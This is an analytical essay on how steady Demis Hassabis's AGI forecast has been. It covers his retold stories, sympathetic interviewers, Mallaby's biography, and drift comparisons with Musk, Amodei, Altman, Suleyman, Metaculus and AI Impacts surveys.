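Accounts of DeepMind's funding differ more. In the film, Hassabis says that finding the first investors was very hard, and another speaker compares backing DeepMind to buying a lottery ticket. A hostile essay in The Critic describes Hassabis as "leveraging this elite social network", meaning the circle around Thiel, Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. The two descriptions are compatible because ordinary investors wanted to know what the product was, so Hassabis looked for the few rich people who already believed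 in AGI. Hodson adds that Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000% when Google bought the company.

### Repeated stories and old footage

Some of Hassabis's stories have hardly changed in a decade. In an early talk shown in the film, he describes the lab's program learning to play Breakout in steps of 100, 300 and 500 games, and by the last it has learned to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the wall. The Wall Street Journal's magazine gave the same steps in October 2026.

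Hodson noted in 2019 that Hassabis often told this story but left out two limitations. The program would fail if someone moved the paddle even slightly up the screen, and would then need thousands more rounds of training. It also relied on a score, which real-life tasks rarely have.

Repetition can make an outlook seem steadier than it was. Hassabis mentioned the 20-year project to Patel in 2024 and has returned to it in later interviews. These accounts all come from him, and he may remember his previous telling better than what he thought in 2010. Interviewers also ask about the plan in his words because they prepare by reading earlier interviews, as Fridman and Levy evidently did.

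The reading list for the podcast interview, for example, has nine items, and six are Hassabis's own talks, writing or interviews. It includes a podcast from The Economist but not Hodson's 2019 investigation from the same publisher. Companies don't normally promote unflattering articles, but anyone who followed the list would mostly hear from Hassabis again.

Footage from the time is the best check on later retellings, and the film has a good deal of it. In 2018 AlphaFold came first in its first CASP contest, nearly 50% ahead of the second team, but its predictions were still no use to biologists. "We knew we sucked", one of the team says. Another speaker, evidently Hassabis, says he might have been wrong about protein folding and that it might still be too hard for AI. Hassabis also told a public audience that DeepMind was a long way from solving the problem. In later interviews, AlphaFold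 usually appears as proof that the plan worked, which makes it easy to forget that he was unsure for a while.

Even so, the film-makers chose which footage to use. Kohs said they followed many lines of research at the lab, and that within a year of starting they pinned up a card with a drawing of a medal, because they had learned that solving protein folding could win a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold became the climax of the film because it succeeded. If it had failed and a different project had succeeded, they could have used the same archive to make an equally convincing film about a different lifelong dream.

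### Interviewers on the company's side

An interviewer who works for the company, or presents its podcast, is unlikely to press hard. According to a third-party transcript, Fry opened a podcast episode with Legg by saying "AGI is coming" and ended it by saying that AGI "is not a distant thought experiment anymore". But friendly interviews can still produce awkward evidence. Hassabis described his plan for a pause near AGI to Fry, with no conditions about rivals, and critics have had good reason to hold him to it.

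*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) is a conversation published in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The interviewer, James Manyika, is the Google executive with whom Hassabis had announced the end of the company's ban on weapons work. None of his 18 questions is about when AGI will arrive, competition between labs, Google's products or military contracts.

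Hassabis goes into more detail about science than he usually does with reporters. He looks for problems with an enormous number of possible combinations, enough data (or a simulator to generate it) and a clear objective. Protein folding has all three. A protein has roughly 10^300 possible shapes, laboratories had already measured about 150,000 structures, and the right shape minimises the protein's energy. He also says he has wanted for more than 20 years to simulate a whole cell, so that biologists could run most of their experiments on a computer.

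Hassabis tells Manyika he has "always defined AGI" as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and Manyika doesn't ask when he first defined it that way. In this version of the Einstein test, the system's knowledge stops at 1910, whereas other versions use 1900, 1901 and 1911.

Hassabis then tells Manyika that "for the next decade or so" scientists should think of AI as a tool, and that conjectures and hypotheses will come from human experts. This is hard to square with his forecasts, because he requires an AGI to come up with good hypotheses of its own. If people will be supplying them until about 2035, AGI by his definition will not arrive before then. In May 2026, he told his Stanford audience that it would come in 2030, give or take a year.

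The conversation probably took place in the second half of 2025, when Hassabis was still giving a range of five to ten years, and the far end of that range would fit. He may also have wanted to reassure the scientists who read Daedalus that they would keep the interesting part of their jobs. Manyika then asked about using AI responsibly, so Hassabis never had to reconcile the two statements.

### The biography

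Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) covers much of what the film leaves out. According to Knowles's Spectator review, *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026), Mallaby recounts that Hassabis's freedom in London worked less well under Sundar Pichai, who was more commercially minded than his predecessor. After ChatGPT, Pichai demanded that DeepMind build its own large language model. Hassabis accepted, but Knowles thinks the book makes clear that Hassabis would rather use AI to fight climate change and disease than to shorten people's emails.

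Hassabis sounded keener when he told Patel that Google's billion-user products were a unique opportunity. The two accounts can both be sincere, since people often come to like a job they didn't choose. Each also suits its audience, because a chief executive benefits from sounding enthusiastic about his company's products, and a scientist looking back on his career may prefer to describe himself as having been a little reluctant. Knowles's reading is a reviewer's impression, which is weaker evidence than a quotation. But if it is right, the turn to products after 2022 was more Google's decision than a change in what Hassabis wanted from AI.

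Mallaby cooperated with Hassabis on the book but still included unflattering material. *Book review*, a post on LessWrong, calls it a very good history of DeepMind that documents some of the downsides. Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist who values knowledge for its own sake, but he also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the gifted boy in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* who trains on war games and ends up commanding humanity's fleet against aliens. The reviewer's main complaint is that Mallaby leaves open whether these two ambitions are compatible, or whether pursuing both makes it harder to achieve either.

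The question affects how to interpret what Hassabis says about racing. A pure scientist has little reason to care which laboratory reaches AGI first, as long as someone does it well and publishes the results, but a person who wants to play the pivotal role has to be involved. Knowles describes the book's narrative as centred on Hassabis's hope of making DeepMind the first company to create AGI, whereas Hassabis told Fridman that winning was the wrong way to look at it.

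## Was his forecast steadier than those of other AI leaders and forecasters?

Up to January 2026, Hassabis's predicted date for AGI was steadier than most of his competitors' dates. After October 2026, when he cut his range to two to three years, it was no longer unusually steady. The comparison uses the same drift measure as before, in which 0 means a fixed date and a negative number means the date is moving earlier.

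### Altman, Amodei and Musk

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, shows that a steady forecast is not necessarily a good one. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, or by mid-2025. In late 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. His date had moved half a year later in more than four years, a drift of about +0.1.

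TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Musk moved his forecast from 2025 to 2026, and that at Davos in January 2026 he expected AGI "by year-end" if xAI could build its infrastructure fast enough. Measured from late 2024, his forecast moved later by about 0.9 years per calendar year. Hassabis's date of 2030 has not arrived yet, and it is easy to keep a forecast while its date is years away.

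Amodei's forecasts are harder to score. In August 2023 he told Patel that a model that seemed like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away, in 2025 or 2026. At Davos in January 2025, according to Gizmodo, he expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. A year later, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he thought AI might be better than people at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that". Over that year, the middle of his range moved about six months later, a drift of +0.5.

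However, Free Press Journal reports his January 2025 forecast as "within two to three years". By that version, his forecast did not drift and was as steady as Hassabis's, so rounding by six months is enough to change the conclusion. The level of ability he was forecasting also rose, from that of a well-educated person in 2023 to that of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2025, so his date for any one level may have moved less than it appears.

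Sam Altman of OpenAI has given the fewest usable dates. A table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists his AGI prediction as 2027–2029, citing a 2024 blog post. If that post was his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the range is too early. He wrote there that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", and even 2,000 days from then runs to March 2030. His January 2025 statement "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", quoted in ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), includes no date. By January 2026 he had said that AI was already starting to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

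At face value, the 2027–2029 range means Altman's date moved about two and a half years earlier in two years or less, a drift of −1.2 or below. Much of that shift probably comes from a change in how he used the term "AGI", since no model met OpenAI's own definition of it in January 2026.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, changed his forecast by the most years. In 2016 he thought AGI was at least a couple of decades away, so 2036 or later. In February 2026, TechBullion reports, he expected human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by 2027. That target is lower than AGI, which explains some of the nine-year difference, but his forecast clearly moved.

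### Crowds and surveys

Company leaders have something to sell, so this section also looks at forecasters who don't. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and revise them at any time. One of its questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), concerns a single system that can do several things an educated person can. For example, it must solve the maths section of an American college entrance exam from images and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A credible statement by the developers can settle the question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote.

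Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI was October 2042 in about 2022 and January 2026 a year later, according to The Decoder. That is a drift of roughly −17 years per year, far larger than any individual's in this comparison. The median was 21 October 2027 in February 2025 and only four days earlier at the end of that October, but by 26 July 2026 it had slipped to August 2028. The drift from February 2025 to July 2026 is +0.6, but the whole delay came in the last nine months, and measured from October 2025 the drift is about +1.1. Since 2023 the crowd has always expected weakly general AI in about two to three years.

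Metaculus forecasters have been much steadier on the site's stricter question, about the first general AI system. Their median was July 2032 in February 2025, April 2033 a year later (according to Longterm Wiki), and October 2032 in July 2026, a net drift of only about +0.1 over those 17 months. This question is the better comparison with Hassabis because his standard is also demanding, and by this measure he was no steadier than a crowd of about 1,900 volunteers.

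AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the medians in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026): 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The median hardly changed in the six years before ChatGPT, then moved 17 years earlier in little more than two years. Between the last two surveys, it moved about four years earlier per calendar year (a drift of about −4).

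The group published the December 2024 answers only in September 2026, so they don't reflect the progress of the past two years. AI Impacts' sample also changed, from about 700 participants from two conferences in 2022 to 2,778 from six venues in 2023. In the latest round, 10% of the people contacted replied, and the group's researchers think the leading AI companies are under-represented because they publish less.

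Wording affects the results even more than sampling. In the same survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The researchers cannot fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this kind of framing effect among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that people who join a field are optimistic about it.

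A newer poll gives much earlier dates, though it is too small to extend the series. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when a system would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought one already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent therefore expected AGI between 2029 and 2031, close to Hassabis's forecast that spring. More than half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

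| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Feb 2025: even odds by 2030 | Jan 2026: the same | 0 |
| Hassabis | Feb 2025: even odds by 2030 | Oct 2026: about 2029 | −0.6 |
| Amodei | Jan 2025: 2026 or 2027 | Jan 2026: 2027 to early 2028 | +0.5 (0 on another report of his words) |
| Musk | July 2020: by mid-2025 | Late 2024: end of 2025 | +0.1 |
| Musk | Late 2024: end of 2025 | Jan 2026: end of 2026 | +0.9 |
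| Altman | 2024: 2027 to 2029, second-hand | Jan 2026: already passing it | −1.2 or below |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Feb 2025: Oct 2027 | July 2026: Aug 2028 | +0.6 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Feb 2025: July 2032 | July 2026: Oct 2032 | +0.1 |
| AI Impacts survey | Oct 2023: 2047 | Dec 2024: 2042 | −4 |

No two forecasters in the table were predicting exactly the same kind of system. The drift figures are still useful because each one compares a single forecaster's or group's predictions with each other, but their reliability depends on how consistently that forecaster or group defined the system. The AI Impacts and Metaculus questions have kept nearly the same wording from year to year, which makes them more consistent than interviews.

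### How far a good forecast should move

A careful forecaster would rarely have a drift of 0. Each year that passes without AGI rules out some of the early dates she considered possible, so her median moves later even if she learns nothing else. Suppose that at the end of 2010 she thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in each of the next 40 years, which puts her median at the end of 2030. If all she had learned by the end of 2025 was that AGI had not arrived, she would spread her probability evenly over the remaining 25 years, and her median would move to mid-2038, a drift of +0.5. She could keep saying 2030 only if she had seen enough good news about progress or had stopped updating her forecast.

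The slippage in Amodei's dates and on Metaculus is therefore partly what an honest forecaster should show. The narrower the original forecast, the smaller the slippage. Legg's 2011 distribution had a median of about 2027 and put the chance of AGI by the end of 2025 at roughly 40%. Once that 40% is removed because AGI didn't arrive, half of the remaining probability falls before the second half of 2030. Anyone who had adopted Legg's forecast in 2011, and updated it each year only because AGI had not arrived, would have been saying "around 2030" in 2025, as Hassabis was.

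### Hassabis and Amodei compare dates

Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarises a session at Davos on 20 January 2026 in which Hassabis and Amodei discussed their AI forecasts. The moderator, Minton Beddoes, began by reading them the forecasts they had made in a conversation in Paris the year before. Amodei had predicted a Nobel-level system by 2026 or 2027, and Hassabis had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Both more or less stood by these forecasts.

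Amodei bases his date on a feedback loop in which models that are good at programming and AI research help build the next generation of models, which are better at both, so progress speeds up. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what the model produced. He also listed parts of the loop that AI can't easily speed up, such as making chips and the time it takes to train a model. He thought this could take a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

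Hassabis agreed that the loop might work for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer quickly. He doubted that it would run as fast in the natural sciences, where someone may have to make a compound and test it. He also counts robotics as part of AGI, and physical machines would slow the loop down. He said that in some fields "you may need AGI itself" to close the loop. If he is right, self-improvement can't produce AGI in those fields, because AGI would have to come first.

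Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts were about three years apart, partly because they defined the target differently. A system that did Nobel-level work on a computer would satisfy Amodei but could still fail Hassabis's standard if it could not control a robot or come up with its own hypotheses. If Hassabis had given a date for Amodei's target, it would presumably have been earlier than 2030. Amodei attributed the rest of the difference to "how fast you close the loop on coding", and conceded that he might be wrong and Hassabis right.

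Reports made Amodei sound more certain than he was. Fortune reported that he told a Davos audience that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the transcript, he says "I don't know" and then that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing most or perhaps all of that work. He may have been blunter at another event that week.

Both men said the thing to watch over the following year was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis added that if self-improvement was not enough on its own, the field would need world models and continual learning as well. In October he moved his forecast earlier, which cut the gap between their dates to less than two years, assuming Amodei's had not changed.

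### Why his date stayed put

Six explanations could account for why the forecast date stayed the same from 2010, or at least from 2023, until mid-2026, and several could be true at once. A number borrowed from Legg, loose wording and leading questions together explain most of the record, and none of them requires special foresight or dishonesty.

The explanation most flattering to Hassabis is that his early forecast was sound. In its favour, the experts in the AI Impacts survey moved towards his date, rather than he towards theirs. Their date was about 29 years later than his in 2022 and 12 years later at the end of 2024. But their agreement doesn't show that the forecast will come true, and Musk's date also looked sound for four years. A sound method should also get the intermediate steps right, and Legg's prediction of an impressive proto-AGI by the end of 2019 failed. This explanation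 will be much stronger if AGI that meets Hassabis's own standard arrives between 2028 and 2031, and wrong if it hasn't arrived by 2035.

Hassabis credited Legg with the number on Stebbings's podcast, which comes close to saying he borrowed it. If he were only repeating Legg, his forecast should change after Legg's. But in 2026 Hassabis shortened his range in October, before Legg raised his odds in late November. So by then Hassabis was probably making his own estimate, unless both were reacting to the same results inside Google. No one recorded an earlier change by either man that would let us check who moved first.

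Loose wording can also hide a change in a forecast, and it probably did in the spring of 2026. In July 2025 Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within five years. In the Stebbings interview, as The Decoder quotes it, he saw "a very good chance of it being within the next 5 years" and presented this as unchanged since 2010. The five-year window had shifted by less than a year, which would normally add perhaps ten points to the odds. If "a very good chance" means 75%, his median date for AGI had moved earlier even though he still said "five years". An interviewer could settle this by asking him every January for his odds of AGI by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035. Metaculus collects odds this way, which is why a ten-month slip in its forecast is visible.

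Interviewers have made it easy for him to sound steady. Minton Beddoes asked each man whether he stood by his earlier forecast, and it is easier to say yes than to explain a change in front of an audience. Fridman and Levy also mentioned a date to Hassabis before he offered one. Patel mentioned only Legg's date, and got a vaguer answer. If leading questions explain his steadiness, his answers should vary more when interviewers don't mention an earlier date, but there are too few of those answers to tell.

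Money is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Alphabet funds Google DeepMind from its profits, while Amodei was raising investment at the time of the Davos session. When Minton Beddoes asked him whether independent labs could last until the revenue came in, he replied that Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025. A company that has to return to investors every year gains most from forecasting that AGI is always a year or two away, a drift of +1, and Musk's recent forecasts fit that pattern well. Hassabis was freer to tell Stebbings that AI was "a bit overhyped" for the coming year.

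But the volunteers on Metaculus have no money to raise, and their date for weakly general AI slipped by more than Amodei's. Freedom from investors could also explain why Hassabis gave a later date than his rivals, but it is a weaker explanation for why his date stayed the same. One could test the effect of fundraising by collecting each leader's forecasts from the months before and after a funding round and checking whether the predicted dates get earlier as the round approaches.

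It remains possible that Hassabis remembers a firmer plan than he had. The best evidence for this is the 2019 footage in which he hopes to see AGI within his lifetime. Later interviews can't settle the question, since he may be repeating his own earlier retellings, but documents from the time could. DeepMind showed investors a pitch in 2010 and 2011, and Thiel's firm presumably kept notes on it. In 2013, Google's lawyers negotiated over who would control AGI once the lab had built it, which is hard to do without discussing when that might be. A mention of "20 years" in any of those files would show that the plan was real, while "30 years" or no date would mean that the 2030 target took shape later.
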